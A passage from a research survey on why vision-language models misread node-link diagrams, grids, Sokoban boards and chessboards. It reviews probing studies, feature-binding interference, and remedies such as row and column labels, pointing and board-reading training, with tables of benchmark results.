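In *Signals Are Present, Predictions Fail*, Yoshida, Kudo and colleagues (2026) looked for lost information in node-link diagrams. Each diagram has five coloured shapes, labelled with letters and connected by arrows. The questions are about a single node, the edge between nodes A and B, or the whole diagram. The main model is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

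They also trained this model on 4,900 examples, once changing only the language model and once changing the encoder as well. Training only the language model is a fairer test of whether it can use what the encoder supplies than a probe is. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Question | Guessing | Original model | Language model trained | Both trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour of node A | 12.5 | 95.5 | 99.0 | 93.5 |
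| Number of arrows entering node A | 20.0 | 53.7 | 71.1 | 63.8 |
| Colour of edge AB | 12.5 | 80.6 | 90.6 | 91.6 |
| Whether edge AB exists | 50.0 | 81.2 | 86.1 | 87.8 |
| Direction of edge AB | 50.0 | 53.9 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| Whether a two-arrow path leads from A to B | 50.0 | 55.9 | 59.1 | 68.0 |

The original model usually detected edges, but its answers about their direction were close to chance. Training the language model alone raised the direction score to 70.8%, equivalent to answering about 42% of the questions reliably and the rest at random, compared with about 8% before. The encoder had not changed, so it must already have supplied some information about direction that the language model was not using. Scores on paths improved much more when the encoder changed too, which suggests that path information is harder to extract from the original encoder's output.

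Yoshida and colleagues used linear probes to show in more detail where each kind of information appears. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the numbers in a vector, and they applied the probes to one vector at a time. In the encoder, the vectors around a node contain information about its colour and shape. Almost all vectors, including those for blank background, contain some information about the total number of edges.

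Information about a particular edge was much harder to find. On these diagrams, probes for the edge's colour, style, existence and direction stayed near chance accuracy throughout the encoder. In the language model, their accuracy rose sharply at the words in the question that name the two nodes. For two-arrow paths, the probes were only slightly better than chance even at those words. The model seems to gather the relevant information about an edge once the question has identified it.

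The encoder may still hold the edges, with the evidence for each one spread over many vectors, none of which is enough for a linear probe. The positive results also need caution, because Yoshida and colleagues count a probe as successful if it beats guessing, and they report the best position in each layer. On a yes-or-no question with 200 test pictures, a probe that guesses will typically score about 3.5 points above or below 50%, so the best of many positions can look successful by luck. The sharp rises at the node names are more convincing than the small differences in the encoder.

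A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe recovers. To test this, Yoshida and colleagues overwrote the vectors at positions where the probes did well and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from overwriting random positions. In a late layer of the encoder, the drop was 56 points larger for a node's shape and 33 points larger for an edge's colour, so the model does use those vectors. For direction and paths the difference was close to zero, but this is uninformative because the model was already near guessing.

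Flowcharts gave a somewhat different result. Probes could decode every property in the encoder, including the direction of an arrow, yet the model answered exactly 50% of questions about direction and paths correctly, the same as guessing. In the language model, signals for an edge's existence and direction appeared in the middle layers and faded before the last layer. The test was narrow, because its questions about edges used only one test layout for each property and always the same pair of boxes, labelled "Return True" and "End".

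A shortage of training examples may explain some of the trouble with arrows. Yoshida and colleagues searched the training data of LLaVA-1.5 for text that describes which way an arrow points, and found it in 0.03% of the examples from the first stage of training and 0.10% from the second. A model can learn from such data what arrows look like without learning to report their direction.

These results don't depend on crowding, since the diagrams have only five nodes. In a version with seven nodes, the probes were slightly less accurate but the pattern was the same. The study therefore helps explain why models read nodes better than edges, but provides little evidence about why they do worse as a diagram gets more crowded.

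### Binding features to the right object

Models may also make errors in crowded pictures because the objects share features. Suppose a model has to decide whether a picture contains a red L among green Ls and red Ts. If it only records which features are present, it finds red, green, L and T whether or not the red L is there. It also has to bind red and L to the same object.

In principle, counting features would help a model tell whether a red L is present among green Ls and red Ts. Each green L adds one to the count of Ls, each red T adds one to the count of red objects, and a red L adds one to both. For n objects, the two counts therefore add up to n if the target is absent and n + 1 if it is present. With five objects, the model has to distinguish five from six, but with fifty it has to distinguish fifty from fifty-one, so a small error in the counts gives the wrong answer.

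If the target is a red L and everything else is green, the model only has to detect whether there is any red, so adding more green letters should make almost no difference. In the first search, the number of objects should matter a great deal. A reader can make that search reliable by checking the color and shape of each letter in turn.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*, applied this psychological account to vision-language models. They asked GPT-4V, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to look for a green L among red Ls and green Ts, with between 4 and 50 distractors. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and dropped substantially as the number grew. When the target was the only green circle among red ones, all four models were perfect regardless of the number of distractors. A version with three-dimensional spheres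 and cubes gave the same result.

The number of objects cannot be the only cause, because both searches used the same range of object counts. But the easy search needed only colour, while the hard one also required the model to recognise shapes. To test binding more directly, Campbell and colleagues had the models describe scenes with 8 to 15 objects. They counted the groups of three objects in which a model could mix up colours and shapes. For example, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to report a yellow X. The models made more errors in scenes with more of these groups and in scenes with more objects.

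The models also counted objects more accurately when each had a different colour and shape than when all were identical. Swapped features can't explain this, because swapping features between identical objects changes nothing. The models may instead have failed to keep similar objects separate, and so skipped some or counted some twice. This broader kind of interference could also explain why extra colours helped in Grid2Matrix.

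### Crowding in people and early networks

People make similar mistakes when they have no time to look at objects one by one. They sometimes report a red square after seeing a green square and a red circle very briefly. In a related effect called crowding, a person can recognise a letter at the edge of vision when it stands alone but not when other letters are close by, even though nothing covers it. The person can usually recognise the letter by looking straight at it.

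Researchers looked for crowding in neural networks well before the current models. Volokitin, Roig and Poggio (2017), in *Do Deep Neural Networks Suffer from Crowding?*, trained small networks to recognise single handwritten digits, then placed other characters beside the digits. Accuracy fell as neighbours were added or moved closer. Digits that resembled the target did more harm than handwritten characters from other alphabets. Printed letters did the most harm, probably because their white strokes filled twice as much of the image, so similarity was not the only factor.

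Volokitin and colleagues found that nearby objects interfered more with recognition in networks that combined neighbouring signals in their early layers. Current models also merge neighbouring patches, but only after the encoder has processed them, so the result doesn't directly apply to them. Training with nearby objects at one distance helped at that distance but not at twice that distance. The researchers concluded that a network would need to train on every possible arrangement, which is impractical.

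### Interference inside current models

The 2024 experiments on binding used closed models, so they could only measure answers. In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (2026), Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues showed Qwen2.5-VL single letters in four colours and four shapes and compared the resulting vectors inside the model. Two letters that shared a colour or a shape had more similar vectors than two that shared neither. The vector for a red L therefore resembles those for a green L and a red T.

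This matters because a model's attention step weights each vector by how well it matches the features being searched for. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an object scores 2 if it has both target features, 1 if it has one and 0 if it has neither. The weights are proportional to e raised to the score, or about 7.4, 2.7 and 1. With four distractors that each share one feature with the target, the target receives 40% of the weight. With 49, it receives only 5%. If the 49 distractors shared no features with the target, it would receive 13%. Larger gaps between the scores would reduce this effect, but adding distractors or making them more similar to the target would still lower the target's share.

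Haputhanthri and colleagues found that most of Qwen's attention to distractors went to those that shared a feature with the target. This is good evidence of competition between similar objects, but it doesn't quite prove that the competition causes the errors, because a careful search would also involve attending to the objects that look most like the target.

Their proposed fix is to have the model point to objects one at a time, writing each object's coordinates, colour and shape before it gives a final answer. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-VL to do this and another to answer directly, using 2,000 pictures of 50 letters each. Both learned to find a single target almost perfectly. When the pictures contained several targets, which should have made the task easier, only the pointing model still did well. It also put more attention on the target and much less on the distractors.

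The pointing model also did better at counting. After training on pictures with at most ten objects, it counted 11 to 15 objects well, while the direct model's accuracy fell to zero on larger counts. That comparison may overstate the benefit of pointing, since the direct model's training included no answers above ten. On photographs, both models struggled even with counts in their training range, though pointing still helped with larger ones.

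Telling a model to describe the objects may not be enough. Campbell and colleagues asked their models to describe each shape before answering, and the models still failed on crowded pictures. Writing coordinates may work better because it ties each step to a place. Molmo's developers had trained it to point. When Haputhanthri and colleagues replaced its attention for one object with its attention for an object later in the sequence, Molmo continued from the later object and skipped those in between. It evidently uses attention to keep track of its place, which the models in Grid2Matrix seem to have trouble doing.

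### Blacking out the rest of the picture

Interference could happen in the encoder, where neighbouring patches exchange information, or later, when the language model selects among the vectors. Dev, Sahdev and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Slots*, tried to separate these possibilities using photographs. An object detector found the objects named in each question, and the researchers blacked out everything else. They tested LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL on POPE, a benchmark that asks whether an object is present, and CV-Bench, which depends more on spatial relationships.

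They then ran the original and the blacked-out photograph through the encoder separately and combined the two sets of vectors. If clutter corrupts the object's vectors inside the encoder, replacing those vectors with cleaner ones should help. If the background vectors instead interfere with the language model's processing, replacing them should help more.

| Vectors given to the language model | Qwen2.5-VL, POPE | Qwen2.5-VL, CV-Bench | LLaVA-1.5, CV-Bench |
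|---|---|---|---|
| All from the original photograph | 78.7 | 79.3 | 64.7 |
| Object from the blacked-out version, background from the original | 79.1 | 79.8 | 65.0 |
| Object from the original, background from the blacked-out version | 81.5 | 80.5 | 65.2 |
| All from the blacked-out version | 81.9 | 80.2 | 65.8 |

On POPE, replacing the background raised Qwen's score by 2.8 points, while replacing the object's vectors raised it by only 0.4. Dev and colleagues conclude that the interference arises mainly in the language model. The other results show the same pattern but much more weakly, and for LLaVA-1.5 the two replacements differ by only 0.2 points.

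Some of the gain on POPE may come from the detector rather than from removing distractions. If a question asks about a remote control and the detector finds none, the whole photograph presumably goes black, which reveals that the answer is no. CV-Bench is less prone to this problem, and the gains there were around one point.

Dev and colleagues also tested giving a model one vector for each object, which Campbell and colleagues had suggested as a possible solution. These vectors, called slots, did worse than ordinary patch vectors. In one test of locating objects from a description, a model scored 65.5 with patches and 43.9 with the best slots. Raising the number of slots from 7 to 144 in further tests didn't close the gap, so besides having too few slots, the method seems to discard useful detail. This could be a particular problem for diagrams, where a thin line between two objects matters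 as much as the objects.

### Applying the binding account to diagrams

Almost all the evidence for interference comes from pictures other than dense graphs, chessboards and annotated figures. Campbell and colleagues used coloured letters and simple shapes, Haputhanthri and colleagues used similar pictures and some photographs, and Dev and colleagues used only photographs. Grid2Matrix is closer to a diagram because the position of every cell matters, but it has no lines or labels. Only Yoshida and colleagues measured how a model represents the nodes and edges of a graph.

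The account does fit some common features of diagrams. Graphs often have identical circles for nodes and identical lines for edges, so the objects differ mainly in position. On a chessboard, many pieces share a shape or a colour. Researchers could test for interference by drawing the same graph twice, once with identical nodes and once with a different colour and shape for each node. The lines, crossings and spacing would stay the same, and the node colours would not reveal which nodes are connected. If similar nodes interfere with one another, models should make fewer errors on the second picture.

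Pointing would also need adaptation for graphs. A letter has one location, but an edge has two ends and a route between them that other lines may cross. A model could point correctly to every node and still attach an edge to the wrong node.

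## Remedies as tests of the explanations

A remedy can help test an explanation. For example, numbering the rows and columns of a board doesn't make its pieces less crowded, so if a model then reads the board correctly, crowding can't have been the main obstacle. This reasoning fails if the remedy also does something else, such as revealing part of the answer. A good experiment therefore also includes cases where the remedy should make no difference if the explanation is right.

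### Finding the step that fails

*Lost in the Grid* (Zhang, Tan et al., 2026) introduced GridProbe, a benchmark for diagnosing a model's main weakness and then trying to repair it. It uses Sokoban, a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a goal. The player can't pull, so pushing a box into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. Every board comes as an image and as a grid of typed characters, with nearly identical questions, so the model's performance on the two can be compared at each step.

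Four short tests lead up to solving a puzzle:

1. Recognition: name what is in a marked cell.
2. Localisation: give the row and column of the marked cell.
3. Single move: predict what one move will do. The player may walk, push a box, or run into one of three kinds of obstruction.
4. Tracking: give the player's position after each of 5 to 20 moves.

The paper's "probes" are questions for the model, not classifiers trained on its vectors. The main task has 225 puzzles with one to three boxes. A model either gives its whole solution at once or plays interactively, making up to three moves at a time and then seeing the new board.

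The researchers assign each model one main weakness. If a model can't predict single moves even from text, its weakness is applying the rules. The threshold is 40%, the most a model can score if it never predicts an obstruction. If a model passes that test but does significantly worse with images than with text, both on at least one of the first two tests and in interactive play, its weakness is reading. For all other models, the weakness is planning, which the four tests don't measure directly. The table gives percentages for five of the seven models, with puzzles solved interactively.

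| Model | Localisation, image | Localisation, text | Single move, text | Solved, image | Solved, text | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 | 89.7 | 99.2 | 98.2 | 81.3 | 85.3 | Planning |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 87.1 | 84.0 | Planning |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 23.3 | 83.3 | 81.0 | 5.8 | 32.4 | Reading |
| Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct | 29.6 | 81.2 | 28.7 | 0.4 | 0.4 | Rules |
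| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 11.2 | 24.6 | 22.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | Rules |

The failed attempts support the planning diagnosis for the two commercial models. Of their 140 failures in interactive play, 131 ended with a push that made the puzzle unsolvable. When GPT-6.1 had to give the whole solution at once, its success rate fell from 79% with one box to 45% with three. Its success rate also fell when the puzzle was given as text, from 77% to 53%.

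That diagnosis may not hold for other kinds of picture. The researchers also asked models to plan how to rearrange stacks of coloured blocks shown in realistic images. GPT-6.1 solved 82.0% of these problems from images and 91.5% from text, a significant gap. Gemini 3.8 Flash solved nearly all of them in both formats.

"Rules" is a somewhat misleading label for three of the four models given it. When the researchers removed the board and stated in words what the two cells ahead of the player contained, Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct predicted 98.3% of moves correctly, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct 96.3% and InternVL3.5-8B 89.0%. These models knew the rules but couldn't find the two relevant cells, even in a text grid, so this localisation problem doesn't depend on pixels. Extended reasoning may help, since the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 85.7% on single moves with reasoning on and 22.3% with it off.

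GridProbe also shows how a hard problem can hide reading errors. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking scored 7.6 points lower with images than with text when it had to solve Sokoban in one answer, but 37.7 points lower on interactive mazes, which use the same kind of board without boxes. Its text score on one-answer Sokoban was only 8.9%, so switching to images could not lower it by more than 8.9 points. A small image-text gap is therefore weak evidence of good reading if the model does badly with text.

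### Adding row and column labels

Printing row and column numbers along the edge of the board raised the localisation score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 23.3% to 75.4% and that of Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct from 29.6% to 88.8%. The labels leave the cells unchanged, and a large magenta dot marks the cell in question, so crowding is unlikely to have hidden it. The models seem to have had trouble counting rows and columns. Three-quarters of the larger model's errors named a cell directly next to the right one, as one would expect from miscounting by one.

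The 8-billion-parameter model located 40.4% of marked cells on 6 by 6 boards but 8.8% on 12 by 12 boards. Its accuracy also fell when the boards were given as text, from 96.7% to 61.7%, so part of the decline with board size comes from counting rather than vision.

The labels supply the numbers that the localisation test asks for, so some improvement there was expected. The gains on puzzles are better evidence. With labels, the model solved 38.7% of mazes in one answer, up from 13.8%, which closed 71% of the gap to its text score. In interactive Sokoban, it improved from 5.8% to 18.7%, closing 48% of the gap. Recognition improved much less, from 44.2% to 50.4%, so poor counting wasn't the model's only reading problem.

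GPT-6.1 showed the same weakness on one style of drawing. It located 97.5% of marked cells on mazes with textured tiles and gridlines, but only 43.3% on mazes with flat colours and no gridlines. Adding labels to the flat mazes raised the score to 88.8%. The flat version is no more crowded, but neighbouring cells of the same colour merge into one area, as the black squares did in Levental's experiment. A recent commercial model can therefore still fail to locate cells on a simple grid when no visible boundary separates them.

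Gridlines alone helped less than numbers. On textured Sokoban boards, gridlines alone raised the localisation score of Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking from 13.8% to 23.3%. Levental also found that gridlines helped only slightly in a test with Claude.

### Adding more help inside the picture

*Is Visual Prompting All You Need?* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests a wider range of visual aids on 500 puzzles from the SPaRC benchmark. In each puzzle, the model must find a path across a grid from a start to an exit while obeying rules set by symbols on the board. The researchers redrew each puzzle with letters at the start and exit, with row and column labels, or with coordinates printed in every cell. A final version kept the coordinates and replaced the symbols with words such as "star".

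Five of the seven open models improved. The largest, Qwen3.5-397B, went from 14.4% on the original pictures to 48.4% with coordinates and words, and Gemma 4 31B went from 2.2% to 26.2%. Qwen3.5-27B had its best result with coordinates alone, improving from 8.2% to 40.0%. The two models that didn't improve stayed below 1% on every version.

Printing coordinates in every cell improved accuracy because the coordinates marked each cell's position. It also added many marks to the board, so accuracy should have fallen if the number of marks had been the main problem. Extra labels sometimes reduced accuracy, though. Qwen3.5-27B, for example, identified the symbols on the board less accurately with row and column labels than without them.

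Adding coordinates to every cell mainly helped the models find the start and the exit. On average, 11.8% of their paths connected the right two places on the original boards, compared with around 90% on the boards with coordinates. The share of paths with no gaps rose only from 68% to about 76%, and the models became no better at keeping off forbidden cells. On the original boards, Qwen3.5-397B recognised the exit 48% of the time and often mistook it for an ordinary part of the path.

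Kaesberg and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gain is expected, because the aids supply information the task requires. The results still help separate reading errors from computing errors. Even with coordinates and words, accuracy fell steadily as the puzzles became more difficult, and most models failed the harder puzzles most of the time.

The researchers also made the boards harder to see, then added coordinates to every cell. The figures below show the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with a clean board with the same coordinates.

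| Change to the board | Qwen3.5-397B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | −2.0 | −3.4 |
| Low resolution | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Rotation | −9.0 | −3.8 |

Low resolution made almost no difference, which suggests that a shortage of pixels isn't the main cause of failure on these boards. But the researchers added the coordinates after degrading the boards, so the labels probably stayed sharp, and the test doesn't show that models can read tiny labels. Rotation harmed Qwen more, though Liu found that a rotated copy can be useful as a second reading because it leads to different errors.

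### Training a model to read boards

A stronger test of the reading diagnosis is to train a model to read and see whether it also gets better at solving. Zhang, Tan and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on 20,000 questions about boards. The questions asked for the position and contents of a marked cell, the contents of a given cell, or a transcription of the whole board. None involved a move or a rule. They changed only the vision encoder and the network that connects it to the rest of the model, so the part that plans and reasons stayed the same.

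| Task | Image, before training | Image, after training | Text, before training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localisation | 23.3% | 90.8% | 83.3% |
| Single move | 50.0% | 89.3% | 81.0% |
| Tracking | 43.1% | 67.9% | 60.4% |
| Interactive Sokoban | 5.8% | 20.4% | 32.4% |
| Maze, in one answer | 13.8% | 67.1% | 48.9% |

The model improved on every task, although the training covered only reading. The share of its wrong answers about single moves that also misplaced the player's starting position fell from 78% to 6%. Its maze score rose nearly fivefold without any mazes in the training data. In Sokoban, the remaining obstacle was planning, and about 155 of the 225 attempts ended in an unsolvable position both before and after training.

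Two further experiments make other explanations for the gain unlikely. When the researchers trained the same parts of the model on 20,000 puzzle solutions instead, its localisation score fell to 2.9% and its maze score to 11.1%, so extra training with pictures was not enough. After training on the reading questions with the boards given as text, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct located only 20.8% of cells in images, compared with 100% after training on images, so practice with the question format doesn't explain the gain either.

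A repair to one part of a model doesn't prove that this part was at fault, so the original encoder may not have lost the positions of the cells. In Grid2Matrix, classifiers recovered almost every cell of much denser grids from the vectors of a Qwen3-VL encoder. In GridProbe, training the language model and connecting network of Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, but not its encoder, raised the localisation score from 11.2% to 100%, so that encoder must already have supplied the positions. The Thinking model's encoder may have learned to present them in a form that the unchanged language model could use.

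### When better reading doesn't help

The Instruct model also shows the limits of better reading. After the training, it gave the player's starting position correctly 98.3% of the time, but its score for predicting single moves from images stayed at 20.7%. Further training on moves raised that score to 84.3%, but the model still couldn't track a sequence of moves and solved no puzzles.

This evidence is weaker than it first seems, because the researchers trained different parts of the two Qwen models. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking offers a fairer comparison, because they trained the same parts of it as of the Qwen Thinking model, on the same data. Its localisation score rose from 16.7% to 92.1%, but the share of Sokoban puzzles it solved rose only from 0.9% to 1.8%. The researchers had predicted this small gain, because the model solved just 3.1% of the puzzles even when given them as text.

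Training on correct solutions doesn't necessarily teach a model to read a picture. Kaesberg and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two small Qwen3-VL models on SPaRC. With the original pictures, the 4-billion-parameter model went from 1.4% to 0.8%, and the 8-billion one from 0.2% to 0.4%. With coordinates and words added to the pictures, they improved from 1.4% to 5.2% and from 1.2% to 5.8%. The smaller model started at 1.4% both times, so a shortage of correct answers to learn from can't easily explain the difference. It seems to have needed a readable picture to learn why an answer was correct. In GraphVerse, where reinforcement learning did raise scores, most of the gain was on problems that required more computation.

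### How far the training carries over

The board-reading skill carried over to new games and tile designs, but not to every kind of drawing. On three sets of tiles that were absent from the training data, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking located between 82% and 92% of marked cells. On mazes from another generator, drawn with the original tiles, the share it solved rose from 10.7% to 64.0%. On the same mazes drawn with new tiles, the share rose only from 8.0% to 16.7%, although the model located cells well. Zhang, Tan and colleagues suggest that it had trouble telling walls from floor in the new design.

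The model got worse on images outside this family of drawings. Its score on mazes drawn by a different program fell from 49.3% to 17.5%, and its score on MMStar, a general test of image understanding, fell from 73.2% to 56.0%. Its text scores hardly changed. The training is a useful experiment but a poor general remedy, because it taught the model to read one style of grid and made it worse at reading other images.

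Zhao and colleagues describe an earlier project, GITA (2024), that tried to avoid this problem by training models on graphs drawn with different layouts, node shapes and line widths. This variety helped the models handle new drawings, which suggests that unfamiliar drawing styles cause some of the errors. But a new layout also changes the crossings and spacing, so the result doesn't rule out clutter as a cause.

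The same survey describes VisionGraph, a benchmark on which models without task-specific training often missed nodes or attached edges to the wrong ones. Training on examples substantially improved their recognition of nodes and edges, so at least some of the errors came from a missing skill rather than unreadable drawings.

### Programs that only read chessboards

Specialised chess recognisers test whether the picture contains enough information. ChessQueries, which Seytre (2026) released in *ChessQueries model weights*, has a vision encoder but no language model. A second network uses learned queries to find the contents of the squares. ChessQueries doesn't write out the board symbol by symbol, so it can't lose its place in a row.

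*Chess Position Recognition using Faster R-CNN* (Govind and Arandjelović, 2026) reports detailed results for a different design. One network finds and names the pieces, and another finds eight points on the edge of the board. The program uses those points to work out how the board lies in the image and assign each piece to a square. The test images show three-dimensional boards from an angle, so pieces can partly hide one another, unlike in a flat diagram.

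The program gets 99.57% of squares right. If errors on different squares were independent, it would read 76% of boards perfectly (0.9957⁶⁴ ≈ 0.76). The actual figure is 76.61%, so the formula pⁿ predicts whole-board accuracy well here.

Chesscog, an older recogniser, makes errors that are concentrated on a few boards rather than independent. *Determining Chess Game State From an Image* (Wölflein and Arandjelović, 2021) reports an error rate of 0.23% per square, which would give about 86% perfect boards if errors were independent. According to Govind and Arandjelović, Chesscog reads 93.86% of boards perfectly and makes at most one mistake on 99.71%. Since it averages 0.15 errors per board, the remaining 0.29% must average about 30 wrong squares each. Chesscog locates the board before it identifies the pieces, so a failure at the first step could easily produce this many errors. A vision-language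 model may fail in a similar way when it loses track of position on the board.

These results show that a full chessboard isn't too crowded to read, at least in images like these. A vision-language model may still lose necessary detail if it shrinks the image or merges patches before the language model uses them. The specialised programs also benefit from a test in which every image uses the same chess set and colours, and the newer program applies chess rules, such as a limit of one queen per side when no pawn has been promoted. Even so, it sometimes mistakes the top of a king, queen or bishop for an extra pawn, so similar shapes and overlapping pieces can cause errors in specialised programs too.

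Real photographs have been much harder. *End-to-End Chess Recognition* (2023) introduced a dataset of smartphone pictures and a program that read only 15.26% of the boards in it perfectly, about seven times the previous best. If errors on different squares were independent, that would mean roughly 97% of squares were read correctly. However, Chesscog needed only two photographs of the starting position to adapt to a new chess set, on which it reached 99.83% accuracy per square.

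### Choosing chess moves from pictures and text

If reading were the main obstacle in chess, a model trained on exact text positions should choose better moves than one trained on pictures. *Learning the Next Best Move with Visual Diffusion Models* (Razlighi, Mahdavi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) compared two related open models, Qwen3-VL-8B trained on pictures of one million chess puzzles and Qwen3-8B trained on the same puzzles in FEN, the standard text notation. On 10,000 new puzzles, the model trained on pictures chose the right move 42.0% of the time and the model trained on text 40.9%.

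After this training, using pictures instead of text was no disadvantage. Both models still got more than half the puzzles wrong, which suggests that the main difficulty was choosing the move. The comparison isn't exact, because the models had different training before the experiment. As in SEAM, the awkward FEN notation may also have lowered the text score. Training on a million boards drawn in the same style also gives a model a lot of practice at reading them, so the result is little evidence of how well a model without it reads a chessboard.

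Razlighi and colleagues also trained a video-generating model on the same puzzles to mark the best move on the board. It found the right move 50.5% of the time from pictures alone, so the limit of about 42% didn't come from the pictures either.

A further test changed one piece in each position. The table shows how often the two Qwen models kept the original move or found the new best one.

| Result | Trained on pictures | Trained on text |
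|---|---|---|
| Kept the original move when it was still best | 91.8% | 90.5% |
| Kept the original move when another was now best | 61.1% | 65.6% |
| Found the new best move | 21.6% | 18.2% |

The text model was given the exact position, yet it kept the old move in about two-thirds of the cases where it should have chosen a new one. A model can therefore fail to respond to an altered piece even when it has no picture to misread. This makes some failures on altered diagrams harder to interpret, although it doesn't explain why models miscount the pieces.

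*StudentSim* (2026) found a similarly small difference when it trained models to imitate chess students. Using a board image instead of FEN changed the score from 0.536 to 0.537 and roughly doubled the cost of training. The score measured how well the models predicted students' behaviour, not whether they chose good moves, so it is only indirect evidence about how well they read the board.

### What each remedy costs

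Some of these remedies are easy to use, while others need new training or many extra requests to a model. The table includes four remedies from earlier experiments for comparison.

| Remedy | Main cost or limit | Explanation it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Row and column labels | The position of the grid must be known | Poor localisation |
| Training on board reading | 20,000 examples and worse results on other images | Failure to use position information |
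| Training on varied graph drawings | Many drawings with known edges | Unfamiliar drawing styles |
| Specialised recogniser | A separate program for each type of diagram | Information lost or unused inside the model |
| Rotated second reading with close-ups | About eleven requests per picture on large grids | Errors that depend on the view |
| Writing a program | Does not correct a misread diagram | Computing errors |
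| Pointing at objects one by one | Extra training and longer answers | Interference between similar objects |
| Cropping to one object | Loses context and can add errors at the borders | Competition from neighbours, mainly in weaker models |

Labels are the easiest remedy when a program draws the board, but that program could usually supply the position as text instead. For a scanned board, a person or program must find the rows and columns before adding labels. Kaesberg and colleagues designed their aids by hand for one type of puzzle and did not test whether software could add them.

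Graphs are harder because their nodes don't have to lie in rows and columns. Coordinates could help a model locate the nodes, but they wouldn't show where each line goes after a crossing. Giving each line its own colour would help with that, as it did in the wiring diagrams, but someone would have to trace the lines in an existing drawing before recolouring them.
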